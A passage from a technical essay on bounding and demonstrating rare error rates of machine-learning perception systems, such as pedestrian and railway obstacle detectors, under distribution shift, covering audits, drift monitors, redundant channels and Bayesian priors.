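If the developers know how much the population will change but have only the pooled count of misses, they can calculate the highest miss rate that the change could produce.

One answer uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. For groups, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Night rises by 20 percentage points and day falls by 20, so the distance is 0.2. A miss is an event like any other, so

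miss rate in deployment ≤ miss rate in the test population + total variation distance.

This gives 0.28% + 20%, or 20.3%, because the bound allows for a detector that misses every additional night encounter. For rare errors, the bound is useless unless the two populations are almost identical. It would support a claim of 0.4% only if the distance were at most about 0.1 percentage points. Correia and Louizos, who derive the same kind of bound for prediction sets, add that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two probability densities.

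Multiplying works much better. Let *t*ᵢ be the share of group *i* in the test population, *d*ᵢ its share in deployment and *r*ᵢ the miss rate within it. Then

Σ *d*ᵢ*r*ᵢ = Σ (*d*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ) · *t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ ≤ max(*d*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ) · Σ *t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

The miss rate in deployment is therefore at most the old miss rate times the largest ratio. In the example, this bound is 3 × 0.28% = 0.84%. Because the bound is proportional to the old rate, it stays useful however rare the errors are.

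| Method | Bound if 30% of encounters are at night | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, reweighted | 0.68% | Misses counted by group |
| Pooled bound times largest ratio | 0.84% | Pooled count and largest ratio |
| Pooled bound plus total variation distance | 20.3% | Pooled count and distance |

The two bounds below 1% assume that the miss rate within each group stays the same. The total variation bound can also cover changes within groups, but then the distance must include those changes and will usually be larger than 0.2.

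Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, reach the ratio rule by another route for tests without failures. Their subject is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. The groups are the kinds of plant fault it must respond to, and a fault that is rare in the expected profile may turn out to be more common in operation. If group *i* has *n*ᵢ tests, the probability of no failure at all is at most e^(−Σ*n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ). A clean test therefore rules out, at confidence 1 − α, every combination of failure rates for which Σ*n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ exceeds ln(1/α). Within this limit, the overall rate in operation is highest if all the failures fall in the group with the largest *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ. The bound is therefore

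*U* = ln(1/α) · max(*d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ).

If the pedestrian detector had missed nobody in its 9,000 day and 1,000 night encounters, this formula would give an upper bound of 0.09% on the miss rate for a car that meets 30% of its pedestrians at night. Combining two separate 97.5% bounds would give 0.14%, so the joint calculation gives a tighter bound when the test has no misses.

Their numerical example shows how much a rare group can affect the bound. The example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five groups of faults. These support a failure rate of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence if the groups occur in the same proportions in operation as in the tests. One group received only 6 of the tests. If its share in operation rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the formula gives a bound 51 times as high, and an exact calculation gives one 40 times as high. Adding 300 tests of this group keeps the bound at or below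 2.2 × 10⁻³ if any group's share rises by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to each of the five groups restores the original bound.

This is a reason to test perception systems in rare conditions more often than those conditions occur. Even if fog makes up only 0.2% of driving, an additional 300 test encounters in fog help ensure that the claim still holds in a year with more fog than usual. Bishop and Povyakalo's method still requires a list of groups within which the failure rate is stable, and a camera can fail in conditions that nobody has listed.

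### Certificates from a transport distance

Total variation treats a slightly darker image as an entirely different one, whereas a transport distance accounts for how similar the images are. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that the images in one must move to match the other. If the deployment population is the test population with every image darkened by two units, the distance is at most two units.

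Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, combine this distance with a limit on how sensitive the classifier is. A Lipschitz constant is the most that an output can change per unit of change in the input. If ρ is an upper limit on the transport distance and *L* is a Lipschitz constant for the loss, which measures how bad the classifier's output is, their certificate is

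expected loss in deployment ≤ expected loss in the test population + ρ · *L*.

The certificate requires the shift to be a covariate shift, and ρ, or a valid upper confidence bound for it, to be known. It also requires a Lipschitz constant for the network, computed from the network's parameters by a sound method. The loss must change gradually, which rules out the plain error count, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the detector's score crosses the threshold.

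To bound a miss rate, the developers can use a loss that changes gradually with the score and is never below the error count. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.5. The loss could be 1 up to a score of 0.5 and fall steadily to 0 at a score of 0.7, a slope of 5. If the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of image distance and ρ is 0.02 units, the certificate adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.01, or one percentage point, to a miss rate of 0.2%. Like the total variation bound, the certificate adds a fixed amount, so it is useful for rare errors only if the shift is tiny or the network's score barely changes with the image.

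The proof also has a gap. It compares the loss on two different images as though their correct answers had the same probabilities, which doesn't follow from covariate shift. Consider a detector that reports "clear road" for every image. Because its output never changes, *L* is zero, and the certificate implies that no covariate shift can increase its error rate. But the detector is wrong whenever the road has a pedestrian on it, so its error rate rises if pedestrians appear in a larger share of deployment images than test images. Developers can avoid this problem for the miss rate by measuring the transport distance only between test and deployment images that contain a pedestrian, but they need to know which deployment images those are.

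### Why unlabelled recordings are not enough

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can label, but developers can estimate the new miss rate from unlabelled recordings only if they make an assumption about the shift. Suppose 18% of the stretches in deployment show a clearly visible pedestrian, and the detector misses 0.2% of these. Another 2% show a faint dark shape at the roadside, for which the detector reports nothing. If the shapes are shadows, the miss rate is 0.2%. If they are people in dark coats, it is about 10%. The images and the detector's reports are the same in both cases, so more unlabelled recordings of this kind would not help developers determine which rate is correct.

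*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data determine the accuracy in deployment only if the assumptions about the shift fix how likely each label is to be correct for each deployment image. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. A method that is right under covariate shift can be wrong under label shift, and the data may not show which has occurred.

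A bound that needs no such assumption has to allow for every possible label. Correia and Louizos do this for prediction sets by using the smallest and largest scores that any label would give each image, and they acknowledge that the result can be loose. For the pedestrian detector, the bound would be too loose to be useful, because the detector reports nothing on about 82% of stretches, and without labels or assumptions every one of them might contain a pedestrian.

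Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate what labels can add. They study prediction sets that must contain the right answer at a stated rate within each class, so that good results on empty roads can't make up for poor results on pedestrians. Each class has its own threshold for including an answer. They construct two deployment populations that need different thresholds but can't be told apart without labels. Without labels, a method that is reliable in both has to return needlessly large sets in one.

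One remedy is to audit the system with labelled deployment data. The number of labels needed per class grows with (log *K*)/ε², where *K* is the number of classes and ε is the permitted error in the threshold, so halving ε takes four times as many labels. The audit also needs a minimum number of labels before it can set any finite threshold. For two classes, a failure rate of at most 0.2% in each and 95% confidence, that minimum is 2,189 per class, calculated from the zero-error formula with the 5% error probability divided by four.

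Unlabelled data are more useful if the developers can justify an assumption. Under label shift, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same as in the test, so

share of stretches with a report = *s* · (1 − miss rate) + (1 − *s*) · false-alarm rate,

where *s* is the share of stretches with a pedestrian. If the detector reports pedestrians on 18.2% of stretches in deployment, its rates of 0.2% and 0.3% imply that *s* is 18.0%.

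All the numbers in this equation come from samples, so *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) computes a confidence interval for each cell of the confusion matrix and for the share of each predicted label in deployment, for instance with the Clopper–Pearson method. A union bound ensures that all the intervals hold simultaneously with the chosen confidence. The confidence region contains every set of ratios of new to old label shares that is consistent with the intervals, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest ratio for each label. These ranges are never wider than those of an earlier method that solved the equations directly with intervals.

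Prediction sets need to account for error in the estimated ratios. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, sets that treated the ratios as exact fell well short of their nominal 90% coverage. In tests that included nuImages, a driving dataset, the new method gave shorter intervals than the earlier one.

This helps estimate how common pedestrians are, but it can't reveal a higher miss rate, because label shift assumes that the miss rate has not changed. If the dark shapes in the example are people, pedestrians appear on 20% of stretches, but the equation still gives 18%. Concept shift is harder still. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate how common each class is, reports no known method designed to cope with it and concludes that the model has to learn about the change, possibly from new labelled examples.

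### Accuracy on rebuilt test sets

Changes too small for anyone to notice can already matter. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They drew images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, yet every classifier did worse on the new images. The table gives accuracies with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals:

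| Classifier | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% (98.1–98.6) | 95.5% (94.5–96.4) |
| Older network on CIFAR-10 (VGG) | 93.0% (92.5–93.5) | 84.9% (83.2–86.4) |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% (82.5–83.2) | 72.2% (71.3–73.1) |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% (56.1–57.0) | 44.0% (43.0–45.0) |

The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. No one could have predicted this from the intervals. For 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so chance can't explain accuracy drops of 11 points or more on ImageNet.

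Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had fitted the classifiers to the old test images. If it had, recent classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. That left a difference between the populations as the explanation. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers almost regained their original ImageNet accuracies.

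Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed much of the drop to how researchers had selected and scored the images. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by selection frequency, the share of annotators who confirm an image's label. This share is a noisy estimate when each image has few annotators, and matching on noisy estimates can leave the new images harder than the old ones. After Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 percentage points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

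Many photographs also show several objects, although the benchmark accepts only one answer. In a hand-labelled sample, 30.0% of the old ImageNet images and 34.4% of the new ones showed several objects. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, scored 315 models by allowing each one as many guesses per image as the image had valid labels. This substantially reduced the gap between the two test sets.

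The gap persists in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), where 36 models averaged 79% on the old images and 72% on the new ones. On new images selected because other models had failed on them, they averaged 23%. That average rose to 45% when only images with verified labels were counted, so some of the "hard" images were mislabelled.

These explanations have different consequences for safety. If the new labels are worse, the classifier may be as good as before, but if the new images are harder, deployment may be harder too. Either way, the error rate measured in a careful attempt to repeat a test changed by far more than the confidence interval allowed. A pedestrian detector won't necessarily lose as much accuracy, but its developers can't cite the narrow interval from their first test as evidence against such a loss.

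Driving data show larger and more obvious changes. In sample images from *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), a detector trained on Cityscapes transferred well to daylight city scenes from another driving dataset, BDD100K, but did worse at night and in glare. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) found that most models for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross are trained on daytime data, and that their reliability at night was largely unknown because there was too little footage to test it. They therefore collected night-time dashcam recordings from six cities. As with ImageNet, differences between driving datasets can come partly from the labels, since some datasets leave far more pedestrians unlabelled than others.

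### Labelled audits and alarms

The most dependable way to find the miss rate in deployment is to label a random sample of deployment encounters and compute a new Clopper–Pearson bound. This method makes no assumption about how the population has changed since the original test. For a target of 0.2%, an audit with no misses again needs 1,497 encounters. If each car has one encounter every ten hours, a hundred cars would need about 150 hours each to record them. The bound applies to the weeks in which the encounters were recorded, so an audit in June is weak evidence about the miss rate in December.

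An audit can also help find where the detector fails. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split a small labelled sample from deployment into two parts. They use one part to train a second model that predicts when the old classifier is wrong, from signals such as the classifier's score or how unusual the input is. They use the other part to calibrate prediction sets that grow when the second model predicts a failure. The overall guarantee holds even if the second model is poor. They warn that an average guarantee can hide poor coverage in one group, since a classifier that covers the 90% of cases it has memorised and fails on all the others still achieves 90% coverage. For a detector, the second model's predictions could show which conditions to sample more heavily in the next audit.

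Developers who label some encounters every week can test continuously for a rising error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound on the error rate from the labelled test.
2. Each week, update a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, using a confidence sequence so that the lower bound holds in all weeks at once.
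3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerated increase.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The method requires random labelled samples in deployment but no assumption about how the population changes.

The absence of an alarm from such a monitor is weak evidence of safety, because the monitor raises one only when the data show that the detector has become worse. If the original test is the one with 2 misses in 1,000 encounters, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the options for the initial upper bound, gives 4.5% at 97.5% confidence, so the miss rate could rise twentyfold without an alarm. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives 0.72%, which is still more than three times the observed rate.

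Averaging over the whole time since launch adds further delay. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.2% for fifty weeks and then doubles to 0.4%. The average since launch passes 0.3% only after another fifty weeks, even if the developers know about every miss. They can restart the average at the beginning of each season, but every restart is another test, so it needs its own share of the permitted error probability. A safety claim also requires the opposite rule, under which the car keeps driving only while recent audits give an *upper* bound below the required rate.

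Zhang and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of labels needed. In their experiments on images, language models and telecommunications, this method raised the alarm earlier than using the true labels alone, and the limit on false alarms still held. Such savings are small when errors are rare and hard to predict, as shown in the section on sample sizes.

Some monitors use no deployment labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a model to estimate the classifier's errors and checks whether the estimates increase. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guarantees of such methods depend on assumptions about the classifier's calibration that are difficult to check. If the error estimator makes the same mistake as the detector, such as classifying people in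 dark coats as shadows, the monitor won't raise an alarm. A label-free monitor can still detect that images have become darker or blurrier without the expense of labelling, and the developers can then order a labelled audit.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All these methods assume that encounters are drawn at random from a population, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. An attacker could print different patterns on a jacket and try each in front of the detector until one prevents it from detecting the wearer. The detector may miss only one in a million ordinary pedestrians and still miss this one every time. No limit on the density ratio applies, because a pattern that never occurred in the test data can become common in deployment if the attacker keeps using it.

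Testing random patterns doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker needs only one pattern that defeats the detector. If the detector finds the wearer with each of 1,000 randomly drawn patterns, the 95% upper bound on the share of patterns that defeat it is 0.3%, which could still be an enormous number of patterns.

Developers can search for such patterns, but Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist. A proof has to cover every input in a stated set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. Complete verification methods can decide whether the network gives the right answer for every input in the set, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the network's size. Faster methods compute a conservative upper limit on how wrong the output can be. If that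 limit is low enough, the network is safe on the set. Otherwise, the method can't determine whether it is safe.

Such a proof holds only for the inputs in the set. A printed jacket changes hundreds of pixels by much more than 1%, so it lies outside the set in the example. To extend the proof to such attacks, the developers would have to describe mathematically every jacket an attacker could wear, from every angle and in every light.

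## Target rates too low to test directly

Demonstrating the pedestrian detector's target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter takes 1.5 million encounters without a miss, which is more than most developers can collect. To argue for such a rate with less data, developers commonly either combine several detectors that would all have to fail at once or count evidence from before the test. Both approaches replace test data with assumptions that can be as hard to support as the original claim.

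### Two detectors that must both fail

Suppose a car has two detection channels, each with its own sensor and software, and reacts to a pedestrian if either channel reports one. The car then misses a pedestrian only if both channels do. If each channel has a miss rate of *p* and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is *p*². Two channels with a miss rate of 0.14% each would meet the target. Showing that both channels achieve this rate requires 97.5% confidence in each, which takes about 2,600 encounters without a miss. Both channels can be tested on the same encounters.

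Without independence, the joint rate depends on the correlation between the misses. Score each channel 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the correlation is

ρ = [P(both miss) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

and therefore

P(both miss) = ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² ≈ ρ*p* + *p*².

For two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Reduction compared with one channel |
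|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 times |

When errors are rare, ρ is close to a conditional probability, as it is for frames from the same drive. With a correlation of 0.01, the second channel misses only about one in 100 of the pedestrians the first has missed, but the joint miss rate is still eleven times what it would be if the channels were independent.

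The second channel also adds false alarms. If each channel raises three per 100 kilometres and the car reacts to either, it could brake needlessly up to six times in that distance. Requiring both channels to agree would reduce the false alarms, but the car would then miss every pedestrian that either channel missed.

### Why separate channels miss the same people

Two channels can have correlated misses even if they share no parts. Let θ be the probability that a channel misses a particular pedestrian, which depends on clothing, light and distance. Suppose θ is the same for both channels and, for any given pedestrian, they fail independently. The joint miss rate over all pedestrians is then the average of θ², which equals

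*p*² + Var(θ).

The rate at which both channels miss a pedestrian is *p*², where *p* is each channel's miss rate, only if every pedestrian is equally hard to detect. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, and each channel misses 9% of them but only 0.01% of the others. Each channel's overall miss rate is about 0.1%, but the joint rate is 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 81 times *p*². The capture–recapture formula for overlooked labels failed for the same reason, because both annotators had trouble with people in dark clothes.

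Using different kinds of sensor can help because different pedestrians are hard for each. The joint failure rate is *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂), where the covariance measures how much the same people tend to be hard for both channels. Darkness impairs a camera but not a laser scanner, so the covariance could be small or negative. But black surfaces can absorb laser light, so a person in a black coat at night may be hard for both. Both networks can also fail on the same people because of their training data, for instance if the labels for both leave out small pedestrians.

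### Correlations between neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how far redundancy could reduce their best-case estimate of 1.5 trillion labelled frames. The figures below include separate test data for each channel and the stricter confidence level that several channels require:

| | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 52.2 million frames | 1.54 million frames |
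| Correlation of 0.01 | 36.9 billion frames | 5.04 billion frames |

At the lowest price considered, labelling 52.2 million frames would cost about €40 million, which a large manufacturer could afford. With a correlation of 0.01, the cost for two channels rises to about €29 billion.

Even the 52.2 million figure depends on the choice of trial. The calculation treats each kilometre as one trial, so it assumes that the channels' failures are independent from one kilometre to the next. With each ten-metre frame as a trial instead, the same formula would require only about 5 million frames for the same detectors. The number is smaller because this version makes the stronger assumption that errors coincide within a single frame only by chance.

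Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether it is realistic to assume that two networks' errors are independent. They trained pairs of small neural networks on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), varying whether the two networks shared their training images, their design and how their initial weights were set. With the same training images, the correlation between errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Different training images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while different designs and initial weights made almost no difference. For the letters, a correlation of 0.58 means both networks are wrong on about 6.5% of images, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

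The correlation was highest where the networks were most certain. With images sorted by the networks' combined uncertainty, it was about 0.25 in the most uncertain eighth and close to 1 in the most certain groups. Some of these shared, confident errors may be wrong labels, which would be counted as errors by both networks. If they are real errors, a second network gives little protection against the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

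The researchers then tried to train the networks to be independent by adding a penalty when one network favoured the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. An extreme penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

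Errors were also far from independent in larger groups of networks. If five networks were each wrong on 7.5% of letter images and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about two images in a million. In the experiment, five separately trained networks were all wrong on about 4% of images.

Five networks each classified three-dimensional digits viewed from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, the most encouraging result of the study, although individual networks were right only 70% to 82% of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlations they found would reduce the required data by at most a factor of ten. They also stress that the findings don't carry over directly to cameras, laser scanners and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. The experiments are good evidence against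 assuming independence, but they don't establish the correlation in a real car.

### Proving independence takes as much data

Measuring the correlation between the channels' misses takes about as many encounters as testing the joint rate directly. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the target rate for both missing the same pedestrian is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The second channel may then miss at most two in 1,000 of the pedestrians that the first misses. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 1,497 pedestrians missed by the first channel, all detected by the second. Because the first channel misses only one in 1,000, developers need about 1.5 million encounters to find them.

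Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a normal approximation. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from *N* trials has a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. For redundancy to pay off, the correlation must be no larger than the miss rate of a single channel, which is the square root of the tolerable joint rate *p*_tol. That requires

*z* / √*N* ≤ √*p*_tol, or *N* ≥ *z*² / *p*_tol.

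At 95% confidence *z*² is about 2.7, so this is almost the 3/*p*_tol of the zero-error formula.

Searching for disagreements between the channels is cheaper because a computer can do it without labels. But the search can't find joint misses, just as comparing labels with the detector's reports can't find pedestrians that both the labellers and the detector missed. The claim depends on how rare joint misses are.

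Redundancy still helps, because two channels whose misses have a correlation of 0.1 will both miss about a tenth as often as a single channel does. Developers can also test the combined system as one detector, counting an error whenever both channels miss. This test needs no assumption about the correlation, but the number of encounters limits how low an error rate it can demonstrate.

### Six channels on a freight train

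Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) are more optimistic in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They analyse a freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h with no crew on board. Its tolerable rate of undetected obstacles is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for safety integrity level 3 (SIL-3) in railway practice. They consider this level strict enough because a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger-train collision.

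The detector consists of three modules with two camera channels each, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The hazard rate follows in four steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggest that current systems can't get below 2%.
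2. Both channels of a module miss 0.04² = 0.16% of obstacles.
3. All three modules miss 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ of them.
4. The train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 1/300 of the limit, whereas a single module would far exceed it. The paper gives the module's hazard rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the stated inputs multiply to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

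The calculation raises 4% to the sixth power, so it assumes that all six channels fail independently. The margin of 300 allows for some correlation. If the two channels within each module had a correlation of 0.06, the hazard rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, still well below the limit. The greater danger is an obstacle that every channel misses, such as a dark object on dark ballast. With two obstacles a day, the system stays within the limit only if all six channels miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. If a quarter of the obstacles missed by one channel were invisible to all six, the hazard rate would be more than 8,000 times the limit.

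Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the independence of a module's two channels needs evidence, and propose a statistical test for it. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A χ² test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent, and if they aren't, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

This test doesn't establish that the channels' misses are independent, as the calculation requires. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark obstacle because neither finds enough contrast anywhere. Passing a χ² test also shows only that the data contain no clear sign of dependence. At the 5% level, such a test applied directly to the misses on 1,000 obstacle images would pass any observed correlation up to 0.06. The paper assumes that the three modules are independent because their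 training and image-processing software differ, but the experiments with letters and photographs give little reason to expect that these differences are enough.

Gleirscher and colleagues do consider bad weather as a common cause of failure. They expect at least one channel to notice fog, snow or a sandstorm and stop the train. This is plausible when the image has no discernible shapes, but less plausible when the image is clear and shows an obstacle that the software can't recognise.

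They also propose a method for testing a single channel. It divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Within each class, an image can change continuously without changing the network's answer. Testers draw random obstacle images until they have seen every class, then continue long enough that they would probably have drawn an image from a further, unrecognised class if one existed. The statistics are those of the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set.

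However, the known classes don't help to find the unknown one. By the rule of three, ruling out an unrecognised kind of obstacle that appears with probability *p*ᵤ still takes about 3/*p*ᵤ random images at 95% confidence. A limit of 4% needs only 74 images without a miss, but showing directly that at most one obstacle in 830,000 gets past all six channels would take 2.5 million.

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) also claims that a fused detector can meet the SIL-3 limit and that such freight trains are certifiable today. The two papers share two authors and an example, so they aren't independent evidence for these claims.

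The argument isn't valid under existing railway rules either. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults, which occur independently in separate processors. An error that a network has learned is systematic and recurs under the same conditions. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that takes such errors into account.

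### Prior evidence and how it can take over

Developers usually have some evidence before a test starts, which may come from an earlier version, simulations, or experience with similar detectors. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence in the prior distribution. A beta prior acts like additional test data. For example, a prior with parameters 1 and 2,000 has about the same effect as 2,000 earlier encounters without a miss.

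| Prior | 95% bound before the test | After 1,000 encounters, no misses | After 1,000 encounters, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 0.30% | 0.63% |
| Worth 2,000 clean encounters | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Worth 1.5 million clean encounters | 0.00020% | 0.00020% | 0.00042% |

In the second row, the prior reduces the bound to a third. That is reasonable if the developers observed 2,000 comparable encounters with the same detector. If the observations came from an earlier version of the detector or from another city, the prior should be weaker.

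The prior in the last row meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ before the test begins, and 1,000 encounters without a miss leave the bound almost unchanged. Even two misses raise it only to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. The formula does not test the prior, but a detector with that miss rate would have about one chance in 100,000 of missing exactly two pedestrians in 1,000, so the developers should conclude that the prior was wrong.

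Developers should report the bound on the misclassification rate before and after the test. If the two bounds are nearly equal, the claim depends almost entirely on the prior, and a reviewer needs to examine the evidence for the prior instead of the test.

The shape of the prior distribution matters as well as its strength. An engineer may be able to defend being 90% confident that the miss rate is below 10⁻³, but a beta distribution, usually chosen for convenience, also assigns a probability to every other range. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that these extra assumptions can seriously affect the result when a test contains few or no failures.

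### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks assessors to state only what they can defend about the prior. In their example, this consists of two statements:

- With probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The failure rate is certainly no lower than a tiny limit *p*_l, because no real system is perfect.

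Infinitely many prior distributions satisfy both statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

For a test without failures, one can find this worst case by hand. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, which is higher than the goal ε. A pessimist puts the whole probability θ at ε, since among the systems that meet the goal, this one is the least likely to pass the test. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above *p*, because among the systems that violate the claim, this one is the most likely to pass. After *n* trials without failure, the confidence in the claim is

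θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Setting this equal to the required confidence *c* and solving for *n* gives approximately

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε).

Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars must drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to this question, with an engineering goal of a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. With only 10% prior confidence, the cars need to drive 476 million miles.

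For the pedestrian detector, suppose the engineering goal is 2 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter, ten times better than the target. The number of clean encounters for 95% confidence in the target is:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 million |
| 50% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 415,000 |
| 94% | 107,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Raising prior confidence from 90% to 95% reduces the number of encounters required from 415,000 to zero. Few experts could say whether their confidence in a neural network is 90% or 95%. The method prevents assessors from adding hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it doesn't test whether their stated confidence is justified.

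Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car when an obstacle is too close. Engineers can verify a simple system like this with established methods. But this supports confidence in the car more than in the detector, and the safety system also needs a working sensor.

Salako and Muhammad list further sources, including verification results, experience with comparable systems and formal interviews with experts. They say the interviews can make judgements transparent and less biased but are not guaranteed to find a single correct prior. If several values of θ are defensible, they recommend repeating the analysis with each. The table above does this for the pedestrian detector and shows that the answer is highly sensitive to θ.

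With a worst-case prior, no amount of testing can support a claim that the error rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to trust any lower rate. The prior also applies only to the question for which it was calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn in their later study of operational testing that reusing it for another question gives results that are too optimistic.

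For the pedestrian detector, this mistake can understate the expected miss rate by a factor of about a hundred. Suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence in the goal and the detector passes 1,000 encounters without a miss. The prior that is worst for the claim "at most 2 × 10⁻⁶" places the bad detectors just above that rate, which gives an expected miss rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The prior that is worst for the expected miss rate itself has bad detectors that miss about one pedestrian in 1,000. Such detectors often pass a test of this length and miss far more pedestrians afterwards, so the expected rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

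### What one failure does to a conservative claim

The lower limit *p*_l doesn't affect the result of a test without failures, but it matters after the first failure. Suppose the detector in the example, with 90% prior confidence in the goal, misses one pedestrian. In the worst case, a detector that meets the goal is almost perfect and would hardly ever have produced this miss. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 3 million encounters with only that miss if *p*_l is 10⁻⁸, and about 11 million if it is 10⁻¹⁵. The assessor can therefore shorten the test by ruling out detectors that are implausibly good.

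Salako and Muhammad extend the analysis to a classifier that can make two kinds of error, and find that logs which don't record the type of each error can be misleading. They first consider an assessor who sets a lower limit only on the total error rate, so a good classifier could make all its errors by missing things and never raise a false alarm. A single false alarm rules out every such classifier. In the worst case, the confidence then falls to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

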